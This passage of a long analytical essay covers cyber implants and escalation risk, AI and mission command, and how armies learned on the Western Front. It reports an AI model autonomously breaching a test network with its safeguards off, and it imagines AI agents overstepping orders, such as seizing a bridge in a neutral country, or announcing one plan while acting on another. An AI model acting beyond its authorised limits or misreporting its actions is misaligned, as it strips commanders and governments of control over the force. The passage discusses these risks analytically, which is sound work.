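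Planting an implant in an enemy network in peacetime completes the equivalent of mobilization and deployment, leaving only the order to attack. The plan gives leaders few options, because they can attack only networks that someone has already prepared. It is also hard to alter, because an implant in a power grid can't be used against a port. Neither limit makes the plan hard to stop.

### Does an implant commit its owner to attack?

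Nitro Zeus was an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid if talks over its nuclear program failed and led to war. Mazzetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, reported that the planning involved thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars, and that specialists placed implants in Iranian networks. The plan was partly meant to give President Obama an option short of full-scale war, and only he could order the attack. The government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect.

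The United States had already spent money and effort and put implants in place, but it left the finished plan unused, as Italy did in 1914. This suggests that such preparations do not commit a government to an attack.

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that it has infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, argue that China built its hacking apparatus both to gain leverage in peacetime and to cause havoc in a war. There is no public record of Volt Typhoon using its access to shut anything down. The case shows that access can go unused for years, but China may be saving it for a war.

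Having access to an adversary's systems does not prove a willingness to attack them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses reported American access to Russia's power grid and raises the question of what Russian action would actually lead the United States to black out a nuclear-armed country. An implant does not commit its owner to an attack, because the owner can always decide not to trigger it.

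### What a government can withdraw

Lin (2016), in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, asked what had become of the implants in Iran after the nuclear agreement. He thought the United States might have erased them but had more likely left them in place, and he doubted that it had told Iran where they were. Outsiders knew that the United States had halted the plan, but could not tell whether it had also removed the implants. Iran would have had the same difficulty, because an implant that its owner has erased looks much like one that nobody ever found, whereas neighbors can see an army send its reservists home.

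Stuxnet's designers had planned for the program to erase itself after completing its mission. But copies escaped from Natanz and could not be recalled. Mazetti and Sanger mention evidence that Israel had rushed out a version without testing it properly, which led to its exposure. The escaped copies could do little to other machinery because the program was so specific to its target.

NotPetya was far more destructive. Hackers from Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program on 22 June 2017 and activated it on 27 June. They could probably have called it off during those five days. Once activated, it spread by itself and permanently destroyed data. Maschmeyer reports that it reached 65 countries, hit Russia's own state oil company and cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of its GDP. The same hackers spent twice as long preparing their next operation,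 BadRabbit, and made its damage reversible, but it affected only about 200 targets.

| Case | What the owner could withdraw | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Zeus | Implants it could still reach | Iran's knowledge of the plan after the 2016 reports |
| Volt Typhoon | Access the hackers still have | American knowledge of the intrusions |
| Stuxnet | Copies at Natanz | Copies on other computers |
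| NotPetya | Probably everything, until 27 June | The spread and the destroyed data |

Discovery is therefore irreversible too, because a rival that finds a government's software in its network will still know about it after the government removes it.

### Use it or lose it

Access does not last, because the target may replace a computer, repair the flaw that let the attacker in, or find the implant. *A Matter of Time*, an article on the short life of cyberweapons, argues that technical features only partly explain why these weapons lose their power to do harm.

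A simple model treats the loss as steady. If λ is the monthly rate of loss, the share of implants that survive for *t* months is

e^(−λt)

If about 10 percent of implants are lost each month (λ = 0.1), 55 percent survive six months and 30 percent survive a year. The average implant lasts 1/λ, or ten months. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite a similar average of 312 days for attacks that exploit previously unknown software flaws. But those attackers were already using the flaws, which gave defenders a chance to notice. Unused flaws may last much longer. In two popular browsers, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the known flaws within three years.

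Axelrod and Iliev also calculated when an attacker should use access that may disappear. In their basic example, the gain available each year is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and using the access halves its chance of lasting another year. If unused access has a 30 percent chance of surviving the year, the attacker should use it at once, even for a gain of 1, but if the chance is 90 percent, the attacker should wait for a gain of at least 3. Waiting is more attractive when the largest gains are rare but enormous, as they often are in international politics.

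This example suits spying and secret sabotage, which offer some gain every year. Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet fits it, because Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. But the attackers had another reason to hurry, because delaying Iran's nuclear program would achieve much less once Iran could build a bomb.

An implant meant for wartime is different, because using it early could start the war. Let *q* be the chance that war is coming anyway, *a* the value lost by waiting a week if it does come, and *b* the cost of starting a war that would not otherwise have happened. Attacking now makes sense only if

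q × a > (1 − q) × b

Suppose the implants would be worth 100 units in a war. At λ = 0.1, waiting a week loses about 2.3 units. Even if an unnecessary war cost only 100 units, which is surely too low, leaders would have to be almost 98 percent sure that war was coming to justify not waiting. Governments search their networks harder in a crisis, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* points out. If implants then disappeared ten times as fast, a week's wait would lose about 21 units and the threshold would fall to 83 percent. The pressure to act early is therefore strongest on leaders who already think war is nearly certain.

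China's behavior suggests that a government can respond to lost access by rebuilding it. In August 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported that American authorities had disrupted a campaign that had run for years through hijacked internet-connected devices. Two months later, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described an operation that had lasted three years. Kapko reports that Volt Typhoon's network switches rapidly from one hijacked device to another, so the hackers probably expect to lose some of them. This is only a partial test, because the devices were the route into American networks rather than implants inside them, and China was not in a military crisis with the United States.

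### How far the likeness to 1914 goes

In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, Gavin compares cyber operations with the railways of 1914. Both take a long time to prepare and then leave leaders little time to decide. Some scholars describe Germany's lead in mobilization as a "wasting asset" because Russia was improving its railways. A cyber implant also loses value over time.

A general who feared delay in 1914 was afraid of losing his own country's territory, but a government that loses an implant in an enemy's power grid is no easier to invade than before. The danger is greater if a war plan relies on the implant. If bombers can fly safely only after a cyber attack has disabled the enemy's air defenses, pilots could die if the implant is lost, and generals would have a strong reason to press for early use.

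The main difference Gavin sees between a mobilization and a cyber implant is that everyone could see a mobilization and knew whose it was. This helped one mobilization set off the next, whereas an undiscovered implant provokes no response. If the other side finds the implant, it can try to remove it without threatening anyone, but Russia had no way to remove the German army from its frontier without threatening Germany.

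Implants may be worse than railways in one respect, because using one warns the defender to look for the others. An attacker who uses only a few risks losing the rest, so leaders could end up choosing between using all of them and using none. The Joint Chiefs similarly told Kennedy that SIOP-62 would work properly only as a whole.

### Why many scholars doubt cyber escalation

In a 2019 article summarized by the Saltzman Institute, Erica Borghard (now Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan argued that cyber conflicts had not escalated because cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. In *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, Erica Lonergan adds that such operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it.

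*The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) argues that attackers want speed, powerful effects and control, but that improving one tends to worsen the other two. It concludes that cyber operations become less attractive as the goal becomes more urgent and important. For example, an attack that takes 31 months to prepare and cuts power for 75 minutes is of little use to a leader who wants to frighten an enemy this week.

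Public opinion may also limit escalation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* cites a survey in which Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects. But it notes that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since acquiring these cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* defines such crises partly by the growing importance of time, so restraint in calmer periods may not predict restraint in a crisis.

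Discovering an implant in a crisis could be more dangerous than many attacks. The target cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to attack, and the intruder cannot do much to reassure it, because access gained for one purpose can serve the other. The target's leaders might attack out of fear, or treat the discovery as another reason for an attack that already appealed to them. They might also dismiss the threat, or take it seriously but hold back for other reasons.

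They could also blame the wrong country. In 1998, during tension with Iraq, intruders got into US military logistics and communications networks, and a senior general worried that they could disrupt a deployment. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that researchers should ask how cyber operations escalate under particular political conditions, rather than whether they do. That seems right, since an implant in a nuclear command network during a crisis is far more alarming than one in a company's email system in a quiet year.

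### If AI makes access cheap

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

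If a government can regain lost access for a few hundred dollars, it has less reason to use that access before losing it. Waiting a week loses the 2.3 units calculated above only if nobody replaces the lost implants.

AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, which raises λ. If gaining access once costs *c*, maintaining it costs about *c* × λ a month. Suppose AI cuts *c* from 100 units to 10 but triples λ to 0.3. The monthly cost falls from 10 units to 3, even though the attacker must constantly replace implants because fewer than 3 percent now survive a year. With this cut in *c*, maintaining access would become more expensive only if λ rose more than tenfold.

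The test probably makes wartime access look too easy. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In Ukraine, breaking in also took less time than the rest of the work. AI may speed up the rest, but a government that counted on preparing a whole attack within hours would have little time to test it. The attack could then spread far beyond its target, as NotPetya did.

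Easy access could also fill networks with implants. Suppose defenders have a 2 percent chance of finding any given implant during a week of crisis. With ten implants in their networks, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. With 200, it is 98 percent. The implants' owners would be under less pressure to attack, but the defenders would almost certainly find an implant during the crisis and might not know whose it was.

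Leaders could reduce this danger by asking, at the start of a crisis, for a list of their own country's implants in the adversary's networks. They could then order specialists to remove the ones whose discovery would cause the most alarm, above all any in systems that control nuclear weapons. The specialists might object to giving up years of work, but this objection would weaken as access became easier to regain.

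## Central control or delegated initiative in forces that use AI

An army can make its plans less rigid by letting the people on the spot change them. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. AI might let headquarters take those decisions back, because its staff could see far more of the battle and write new plans much faster. But AI might also force armies to delegate more, because machines can keep fighting after the enemy has cut them off from headquarters.

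### What mission command allows

The idea of delegated initiative comes from the Prussian army, and German officers later called it *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over Prussia at Jena in 1806. Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* dates it to 1858, when the regent of Prussia told his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. Breech-loading rifles soon made the change urgent, because troops could no longer fight in close columns that one officer could direct. Conservative officers objected for decades that a complicated infantry attack needed standard drills, but the regulations of 1888 favored independence.

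Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke, the uncle of the 1914 chief of staff, gave the main argument for delegated initiative. He thought no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, since each battle created a new situation. The officer who could see that situation should therefore be free to make a new plan. Moltke made an exception for mobilization and the first assembly of the army, which he thought a staff could calculate in advance. The German army of 1914 still encouraged junior officers to improvise in battle while scheduling their trains to the minute.

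Mission command still involves control. The commander issues a statement of intent, usually a short paragraph giving the purpose, the key tasks and the desired result, and subordinates must stay within it. The commander also continues to supervise them. The U.S. Army recommends tighter control when many units must act together, as in a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit.

Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, distinguishes three degrees of freedom in German practice. Usually an officer chooses only how to carry out his mission. He may depart from the mission if the situation has changed fundamentally and he has no time or means to ask, but he must report this as soon as he can. The test is whether his commander, had he known what was coming, would have given the same mission. In rare cases an officer may even go beyond the commander's intent,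 to seize an opportunity nobody imagined or to save his unit from pointless destruction, although German doctrine does not spell this out. The infantry regulations of 1906 required officers not to carry out orders that events had made obsolete, but an officer who disobeyed took full responsibility.

### Sicily, 1943

On the night of 9 July 1943, 3,400 American paratroopers flew to Sicily to form a barrier inland from the beaches where the main army would land. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones, so they could not follow their plan when they landed, but they knew its purpose. According to the U.S. Army, small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks. One depleted force neutralized 16 pillboxes that controlled key roads. Some German reports put the number of attackers at ten times the true figure.

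The Army took this account from a popular website, and it probably gives the paratroopers too much credit for the success of the invasion. Still, they would have achieved much less if they had waited for new orders.

Two nights later, Allied gunners mistook planes carrying more paratroopers for German bombers and shot down 23 of 144. Individual gunners could not have prevented this on their own initiative, because every crew needed the same warning and the same order to hold fire. Crane (2017) similarly argues in *Mission Command and Multi-Domain Battle Don't Mix* that when aircraft, ships, hackers and ground troops in a modern war all have to act within the same brief window, a unit that improvises can ruin the plan for the rest.

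Crane also thinks that armies judge initiative mostly by its results. In May 1940 the German general Heinz Guderian had permission only for a "reconnaissance in force", but he drove on toward the English Channel, and people still praise him for it. They condemn the Japanese general Mutaguchi Renya for taking similar liberties with his orders when he invaded India in 1944, because he lost.

### When initiative commits a government

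On 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, a Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden. They blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked. According to Japan's National Diet Library, the Cabinet immediately decided not to expand the conflict, but the army kept advancing. On 21 September the Japanese commander in Korea sent reinforcements across the border without permission, and the Cabinet agreed the next day to pay for them. Within five months the army held most of Manchuria's main cities.

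This was mutiny rather than mission command, since the officers faked the emergency and ignored explicit instructions. But once the troops were fighting, ministers had to either support them or publicly disown them. Officers who defied Tokyo could still count on their troops, because Japanese regulations required soldiers to obey even illegal orders from their superiors and protected them from punishment for doing so. A drone that carried out any order from its local commander would be just as useful to such officers.

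General Douglas MacArthur's advance in Korea in 1950 is closer to real delegation. George Marshall, the US defense secretary, had told him to feel unhampered in advancing north of the 38th parallel. In late October MacArthur lifted a restriction on sending American troops up to the Chinese border. When the Joint Chiefs questioned him, he cited Marshall's message, and they let his order stand. Chinese troops had already entered Korea, and they inflicted a defeat that led to what Crane calls the longest retreat in American military history. Washington had meant to decide how close to China American troops would go, but Marshall's loose wording helped MacArthur make that decision himself.

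### Two predictions about AI

Who should respond to a surprise depends partly on time. Headquarters can direct the response only if

time to report + time to replan + time to send the order < time the opportunity lasts

Suppose a gap in the enemy's line will stay open for an hour. If a report takes 10 minutes to reach headquarters, a new plan takes 90 and the order takes another 10, headquarters needs 110 minutes to respond, so the officer at the gap has to act alone. If AI cuts replanning to 10 minutes, headquarters can respond in 30. If jamming then makes each message take 40 minutes, the total rises to 90, and the officer has to act alone again. An army that uses AI could therefore switch between central control and delegation from one day to the next, depending on how badly its communications are jammed.

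People who expect centralization argue that live data tempts senior leaders to intervene. Air University's *Mission Command* describes leaders who feel compelled to step in when a subordinate deviates slightly from what they expected, which erodes trust on both sides. Access to such data is spreading fast. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Maven Smart System had 20,000 active users in 2025 and that every US combatant command had licenses by early 2026. They also think AI could greatly shorten the 72 hours of planning behind each day's air missions. Pilots with a more recent plan would have less reason to depart from it.

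Software could also centralize control without any general asking for it. Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that AI systems already shape which options commanders see. Colonel Adam Ropelewski warns in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that junior commanders may default to an algorithm's advice. If every captain follows the same program's advice, whoever configures it has much of the influence a general used to have.

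Radio is a precedent that supports this prediction. Between the world wars, some German officers argued that radio had reduced the need for independence. The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels, partly because better communications let commanders lead their subordinates closely. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 percent. Senior generals, however, often used their freedom to exceed their orders. Stahel, who summarizes this research, notes that the three divisions were mostly on the defensive, so the finding may not hold for attacks.

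Those who expect more delegation argue that an enemy will probably jam or destroy the links to headquarters. AI could also give a junior officer resources that only a much larger staff used to have. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry captain in 2028 who works with satellite data, terrain models, small drones and armed robotic vehicles. The captain would need less help from higher headquarters to make a good plan.

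### Ukraine, the United States and China

The war in Ukraine has provided evidence for both predictions. Drone video and Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map, let a senior officer watch a single assault from far away, and some Ukrainian soldiers have complained that their superiors then try to direct it. Jamming works against central control by cutting radio links. Both sides have added AI to drones to help them identify and follow targets, and the company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. Such a kit can keep a drone on its target for the last part of the flight if the radio link fails, but a pilot has usually chosen the target already.

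Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 combined central planning with some autonomy. The security service prepared it for about a year and a half under President Zelensky's supervision and smuggled 117 drones into Russia. Pilots flew them remotely. According to the service, some drones lost their signal and continued along planned routes using AI. Leaders had already approved the targets and timing, so autonomy at the end of the flight barely reduced their control.

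Ukraine also steers its drone units with incentives. Units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment. The government can shift effort toward one type of target by raising the points for it, without ordering any attack, and units remain free to choose their methods. But a points table is a poor substitute for a commander's intent, because a unit may chase high-scoring targets that matter little to the battle around it.

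American experience so far comes more from exercises. The U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* reports that in February 2026, observers from the 25th Infantry Division used the prototype of a new command network to request artillery fire from an observation post. A general could use the same network to watch a sergeant call for fire. The Army is also testing a central office that helps units with data problems, which one general compared to an emergency number. Shared data may therefore make units more dependent on outside help.

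The brigade of the 101st Airborne is better evidence that fast planning can support delegation. It used AI to write its orders sooner, which gave its battalions more time that they could use to prepare in their own way. The Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence in June 2026 but moved the center's work to another office, so the closure does not mean that the Army has abandoned mission command.

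Good evidence on China is scarce. Ropelewski argues that Chinese leaders distrust junior officers and, to protect political oversight, limit the army's use of AI. If so, China would be more likely to use AI to centralize control. But his source for the limits is 2019 testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, and Chinese practice may have changed a lot since then.

### Giving a machine the commander's intent

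A statement of intent can be short because its reader already knows most of what matters. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant, who commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War, told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's resources. He asked Sherman for his own plan. Sherman sent it six days later and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Officers can infer what a short order leaves out from their shared training, their knowledge of the commander and their sense of what would get them court-martialed.

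An AI agent has to fill gaps in its orders using its training data, its developer's instructions and any documents the staff has given it. Current language models can usually restate an order and explain its purpose, so the claim in INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately is too sweeping for them. It is harder to predict when they will decide that an order no longer applies.

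Suppose a unit has orders to hold a bridge so that a division can cross at noon, but at ten the division turns south toward a different crossing. A simple program would keep defending the bridge. Human officers make this mistake too. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023) quotes the military writer Woide on the "disastrous consequences of literal submission to the order." A good officer would see that the bridge no longer mattered and go help at the new crossing.

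An AI agent might do the same, or it might reason that the division still needs a bridge and seize a different one in a neutral country, two kilometers away. Most officers would know without being told that this was a decision for the government, though some, like those of the Kwantung Army, have acted anyway.

Delegation can also fail because of human ambition. Stahel describes German generals who pursued their own plans while claiming to follow orders "to destroy the enemy". An AI agent has no career to advance, but if its developers had rewarded it for destroying targets, it might interpret a broad aim in much the same way. Units using the same model might also all misread an order at once.

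A commander could check an agent's understanding by asking for its plan, as Grant did with Sherman. Staff officers could also test the agent in twenty simulated changes of situation and compare its actions with what the commander would have wanted. They should repeat each test and record both what the agent announces and what it does, because the two could differ for the models in Payne's wargames.

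*Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent and limits into AI systems so that they apply continuously, instead of relying on a person to step in occasionally. This would work better for limits than for aims. A drone can check whether it is about to cross a border, but it would have much more trouble checking whether the commander still wants the bridge. Commanders could make the second check easier by writing down the assumptions behind an order, such as "This order assumes that the division will cross here." The agent could then monitor that assumption and ask for new instructions if it no longer holds.

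### Which decisions to keep

Delegation makes a force less bound to its plan but often harder for political leaders to restrain, because they know less about what each unit will do next and must get a halt order to many units acting independently. An army can be easy to restrain without being adaptable, or the reverse. In 1914 the Kaiser could halt a division at the Luxembourg border, although his army could not improvise a war in the east. The Japanese Cabinet could not stop the Kwantung Army when it improvised the conquest of Manchuria in 1931.

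Governments can keep some central control and still allow some initiative by delegating certain kinds of decision and keeping others. Units could choose their own routes, timing and methods, while leaders reserved a short list of decisions, such as crossing a border or attacking a nuclear-armed country for the first time. An AI agent would need that list in a form it could check its actions against.

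Each decision on the list could delay a unit when it needs to act. A unit that reached the border with its radios jammed would have to wait, even if the enemy was escaping or friendly troops on the other side needed help. A longer list would cause more of these delays, and commanders would press for exceptions. A government that granted exceptions freely could end up paying for an advance it had not ordered, as the Japanese Cabinet did.

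## How armies changed their routines on the Western Front

An officer who is free to improvise can correct a mistake in his own sector, but other units go on making it until the army changes its routine. The fourth kind of rigidity, slowness to learn, delays that change. The First World War was a hard test of how quickly armies could learn, because their 1914 plans had failed by December and every army then had to work out how to attack and defend trenches while fighting.

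### The barrage of 1 July 1916

Attackers soon depended on artillery, which fired to a timetable. A barrage, or sustained line of shellfire, kept defenders under cover while infantry approached. In many fire plans of 1916, gunners kept the barrage on one enemy trench until a set minute and then "lifted" it to the next. The infantry had to reach the first trench before the defenders climbed out of their dugouts.

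The infantry had to reach the enemy trench before the defenders could set up their machine guns, and a small error in the assumed walking speed could make them arrive too late. Suppose the barrage moved forward at 50 yards a minute and heavily loaded men crossed broken ground at 25. The barrage would pass a trench 500 yards away after 10 minutes and the infantry would reach it after 20, so the defenders would have 10 minutes to prepare.

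The British attacked near the river Somme at 7:30 on the morning of 1 July. They fired about 1.6 million shells in the bombardment and assault barrage, according to *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981), a US Army study of German tactics. At 7:20 they had exploded a huge mine at Hawthorn Redoubt, according to the blog post *This week in history battle of Somme* (2018). VIII Corps lifted its barrage at the same moment, which gave the Germans ten minutes' warning. Elsewhere the infantry fell behind the barrage, which moved on to the next objective without them.

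A battery commander could have changed his fire quickly if he had known where the infantry were. But telephone wires were almost the only link between the infantry and the guns, and shellfire cut any that were not buried. A runner might take an hour to bring back a message, and by then the barrage would be several trenches farther on. Bringing the barrage back could also kill men in a neighboring unit that had kept up with it.

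The British suffered 57,470 casualties that day, including 19,240 dead. The timetable was only one cause. General Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander-in-chief, had insisted on attacking the second German line as well as the first, which spread the shells too thinly, according to the National Army Museum. Most of the troops were also inexperienced volunteers.

The French, attacking alongside the British, lost about 1,590 men and succeeded almost everywhere. Philpott and Boff (2019) point out in *Transforming War, 1914–1918* that the neighbouring British XIII Corps did too, but with heavier losses. According to The Observation Post, a blog on artillery history, the British had an army-wide artillery instruction for the first time, but each corps wrote its own fire plan within it. The army could learn from these differences by comparing the corps that had succeeded with those that had failed.

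In the following months the British used the creeping barrage much more often, moving their fire forward in short steps just ahead of the infantry. The barrage still followed a timetable, but less error could build up before each step.

### The German defense in depth

The Germans also suffered badly on the Somme. General von Falkenhayn, who had replaced Moltke as chief of the General Staff, insisted on holding the front trench, so German commanders packed it with men, and British guns killed them there. The high command dismissed some officers who failed to retake a lost trench, which gave the others a strong reason not to try anything else.

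Some staff officers already had a better idea for organizing the defense. In 1915 the Germans had captured a French document describing a thin line of outposts with strongpoints and reserves behind it. Several German units had developed similar methods, but Lupfer finds that Falkenhayn neither understood nor encouraged them.

At the end of August 1916, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg replaced Falkenhayn, with Erich Ludendorff as his deputy. Ludendorff toured the front and asked for accurate reports instead of flattering ones. General Hermann von Kuhl, an army group's chief of staff, sent officers to watch battles and fill in questionnaires afterward. He also invited front-line officers to talk to him, though they were reluctant at first.

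The revision began with a conference at Cambrai on 8 September. The high command issued its main lessons from the recent fighting on 25 September, rules for building positions on 13 November, and *The Principles of Command in the Defensive Battle in Position Warfare* on 1 December. Colonel Max Bauer and Captain Hermann Geyer wrote the *Principles*, which no longer required the army to hold the front line at all costs.

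Defenders now occupied three zones. A few men in the outpost zone, 500 to 1,000 meters deep, watched for attacks and disrupted them. Behind it was a battle zone 1,500 to 3,000 meters deep, with hidden machine guns, often on slopes that British observers could not see. Reserves and heavy guns were farther back. Attackers who got into the battle zone would be tired, disorganized and beyond the reach of much of their own artillery when the counterattack came.

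The counterattack had to come within minutes, so the army also changed who gave the orders. The battalion commander at the front took control of any reinforcements that entered his sector, even if their commander outranked him.

Many officers doubted that hastily trained soldiers could fight this way. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, the army's leading expert on defensive battles, feared that men allowed to leave their trenches would scatter. Ludendorff published Lossberg's objections in an official training manual, but he was less tolerant of commanders who neglected the new methods. Two German generals lost their commands because they had kept their reserves too far back when the French attacked at Verdun in December.

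The German army opened new schools for senior officers in February and March 1917 and supplied ammunition for live practice despite shortages. The first big test of the new method came when the British attacked at Arras on 9 April. The Sixth Army had applied it halfheartedly, with its reserves too far away, and lost a lot of ground. Ludendorff telephoned officers who had been in the fighting, decided that the principles were sound, and sent Lossberg to take over as the Sixth Army's chief of staff. On 14 April some British battalions attacked at 5:30 a.m. and were back where they had started by 8:00, after losing two-thirds of their leading units.

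The French made the opposite mistake two days later. General Robert Nivelle had retaken ground at Verdun with a fast barrage and small groups of infantry. After becoming commander-in-chief, he applied the same method on a huge scale without checking whether it still fitted, saying, "We have the formula." His staff ignored reports of the new German defense, and he kept to his plan even after learning that the Germans had captured it. The infantry could not keep up with the barrage, and the attack's failure led to widespread mutiny.

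The Germans kept checking whether their defensive tactics worked. In October 1917 they put more men in the front line to stop shallow British attacks, found that this only raised their casualties, and went back to a thin line.

The Germans changed their defense over seven months, from September to April, which included a quiet winter. The British were quicker but less successful when they adopted a similar defense from captured German papers in the winter of 1917. They did not change their training and chain of command enough to suit it. On 21 March 1918 the Germans overran the British forward zone and took about 21,000 prisoners, though fog and a very heavy bombardment also helped them.

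Lupfer's account may flatter the Germans, because he relies heavily on memoirs by men who were proud of the new doctrine. His own evidence shows that the change was incomplete. A senior German staff officer complained that in March 1918 too many units still waited for permission to advance.

### The British platoon, early 1917

On the Somme, much of the British infantry advanced in long lines, partly because commanders thought new soldiers could not manage anything more complicated. A line of riflemen had few ways to deal with a surviving machine gun. British doctrine treated the Lewis gun, a light machine gun, mainly as a defensive weapon, according to the Western Front Association's *Tanks and Storm Troopers*.

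Marble (2013), in *British Artillery on the Western Front in the First World War*, notes that the Fourth and Fifth Armies both compiled their lessons soon after the battle, which led headquarters in France to issue a batch of new pamphlets. MikeMeech (2020), in a history forum post titled *BEF battalion reorganization 1916/17*, reproduces a Fourth Army paper on the infantry's problem dated 12 December 1916. Brigadier General Arthur Solly-Flood was meanwhile working on the same problem in what became the pamphlet SS 143.

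Headquarters set out the new platoon organisation on 7 February 1917, and the training manual SS 143 followed that month. The US War Department reprinted the manual as *Instructions for the Training of Platoons for Offensive Action* (1917). A typical platoon had four nine-man sections, one each of riflemen, hand grenadiers, rifle grenadiers and Lewis gunners. If a strongpoint held the platoon up, the rifle grenadiers and Lewis gunners fired at it while the other two sections moved around its sides. The lieutenant could now deal with small obstacles using his platoon's own weapons, without a barrage that he could not call back.

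The pamphlet required platoon and section commanders to act without waiting for orders, a small-scale version of mission command. But headquarters also imposed a "normal formation" for every attack, because training time was short and junior commanders were inexperienced. A lieutenant could at least start from an arrangement his men had practiced.

Casualties slowed the change more than conservatism did. *Haig and the Implementation of Tactical Doctrine on the Western Front* (Pugsley, 2011) reports that the 34th Division lost 15,968 men in 1916, the equivalent of 88 percent of a full division of about 18,000. After Arras, a British general complained that most of his 700 replacements had enlisted only seven to nine weeks earlier. The corps also had no common doctrine, so a division that moved between corps might have to learn new procedures.

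Lock (2023), in *They learn best by teaching and making their own mistakes*, followed ten British and Australian divisions from September 1916 to April 1917. The divisions learned different lessons, depending on their experience and leaders. The army tried out new methods in the divisions it considered best, then wrote down what had worked so that the others could use it. Lock finds a clear improvement among divisions that had time to train in the new methods. This fits the view that training mattered more than written guidance alone, although rest may also have contributed, since divisions with time to train also had time to rest.

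### Artillery without ranging shots at Cambrai

Before an attack, gunners fired ranging shots at their targets, watched where the shells fell and corrected their aim. This process, called registration, made up for bad maps, worn barrels and the weather. The Germans could also tell from it where the attack was coming, and a long bombardment gave them days to bring up reserves.

Firing accurately without registration meant measuring each source of error instead. Ignoring air resistance, a shell's range is

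R = v² × sin(2θ) / g

where *v* is its speed on leaving the barrel, θ is the barrel's angle and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If wear reduces *v* by 1 percent, the range falls by about 2 percent. At 8,000 yards the shell lands roughly 160 yards short, which could put it among infantry following close behind the barrage. Air resistance changes the figure but does not remove the danger.

By 1917 the British had the pieces of a solution. Surveyors fixed the position of each gun on an accurate map. Troops located German guns by comparing when the sound reached each microphone in a line, a method the physicist Lawrence Bragg helped develop. Gunners test-fired their guns behind the lines to measure muzzle velocity, and used weather reports to correct for wind, temperature and air pressure.

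Brigadier General Hugh Tudor, who commanded the 9th (Scottish) Division's artillery, proposed using these methods for a surprise attack near Cambrai. He took the idea to the corps holding that sector, and it reached General Julian Byng's Third Army, where it merged with a plan from the Tank Corps. Gunners had reason to be wary, since a mistake in the calculations would kill their own infantry. The army had also relied on long bombardments to cut barbed wire. Tanks could crush the wire instead, which helped make the new gunnery practical.

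About a thousand guns opened fire together at 6:20 on the morning of 20 November 1917, without first registering their targets. The British advanced three to four miles in places that day, farther than they had in months of fighting at Ypres. They could not keep up the advance, and a German counterattack on 30 November recovered much of the ground. Even so, the surprise had worked, and the British used the same kind of fire in their successful offensives of 1918.

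### Was there a learning curve?

In the early 1990s some British historians began to describe the British army's improvement as a "learning curve". Peter Simkins, one of them, later explained that the phrase was mainly shorthand for rejecting the idea that stupid generals had thrown away their soldiers' lives. Philpott and Boff think these historians have won the argument, and that all three main armies in the west changed quickly, though in different ways. They criticize the historian Williamson Murray for still describing the war's military developments as a story of inefficiency.

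Aimée Fox, in *Learning to Fight* (2017), disputes that progress was smooth. She studies the British army in France, the Middle East and other theaters, and finds that lessons spread through personal contacts and informal exchanges as well as official pamphlets, often unevenly. Lupfer is harsher about the British, judging that their high command did not look for better tactics with enough determination.

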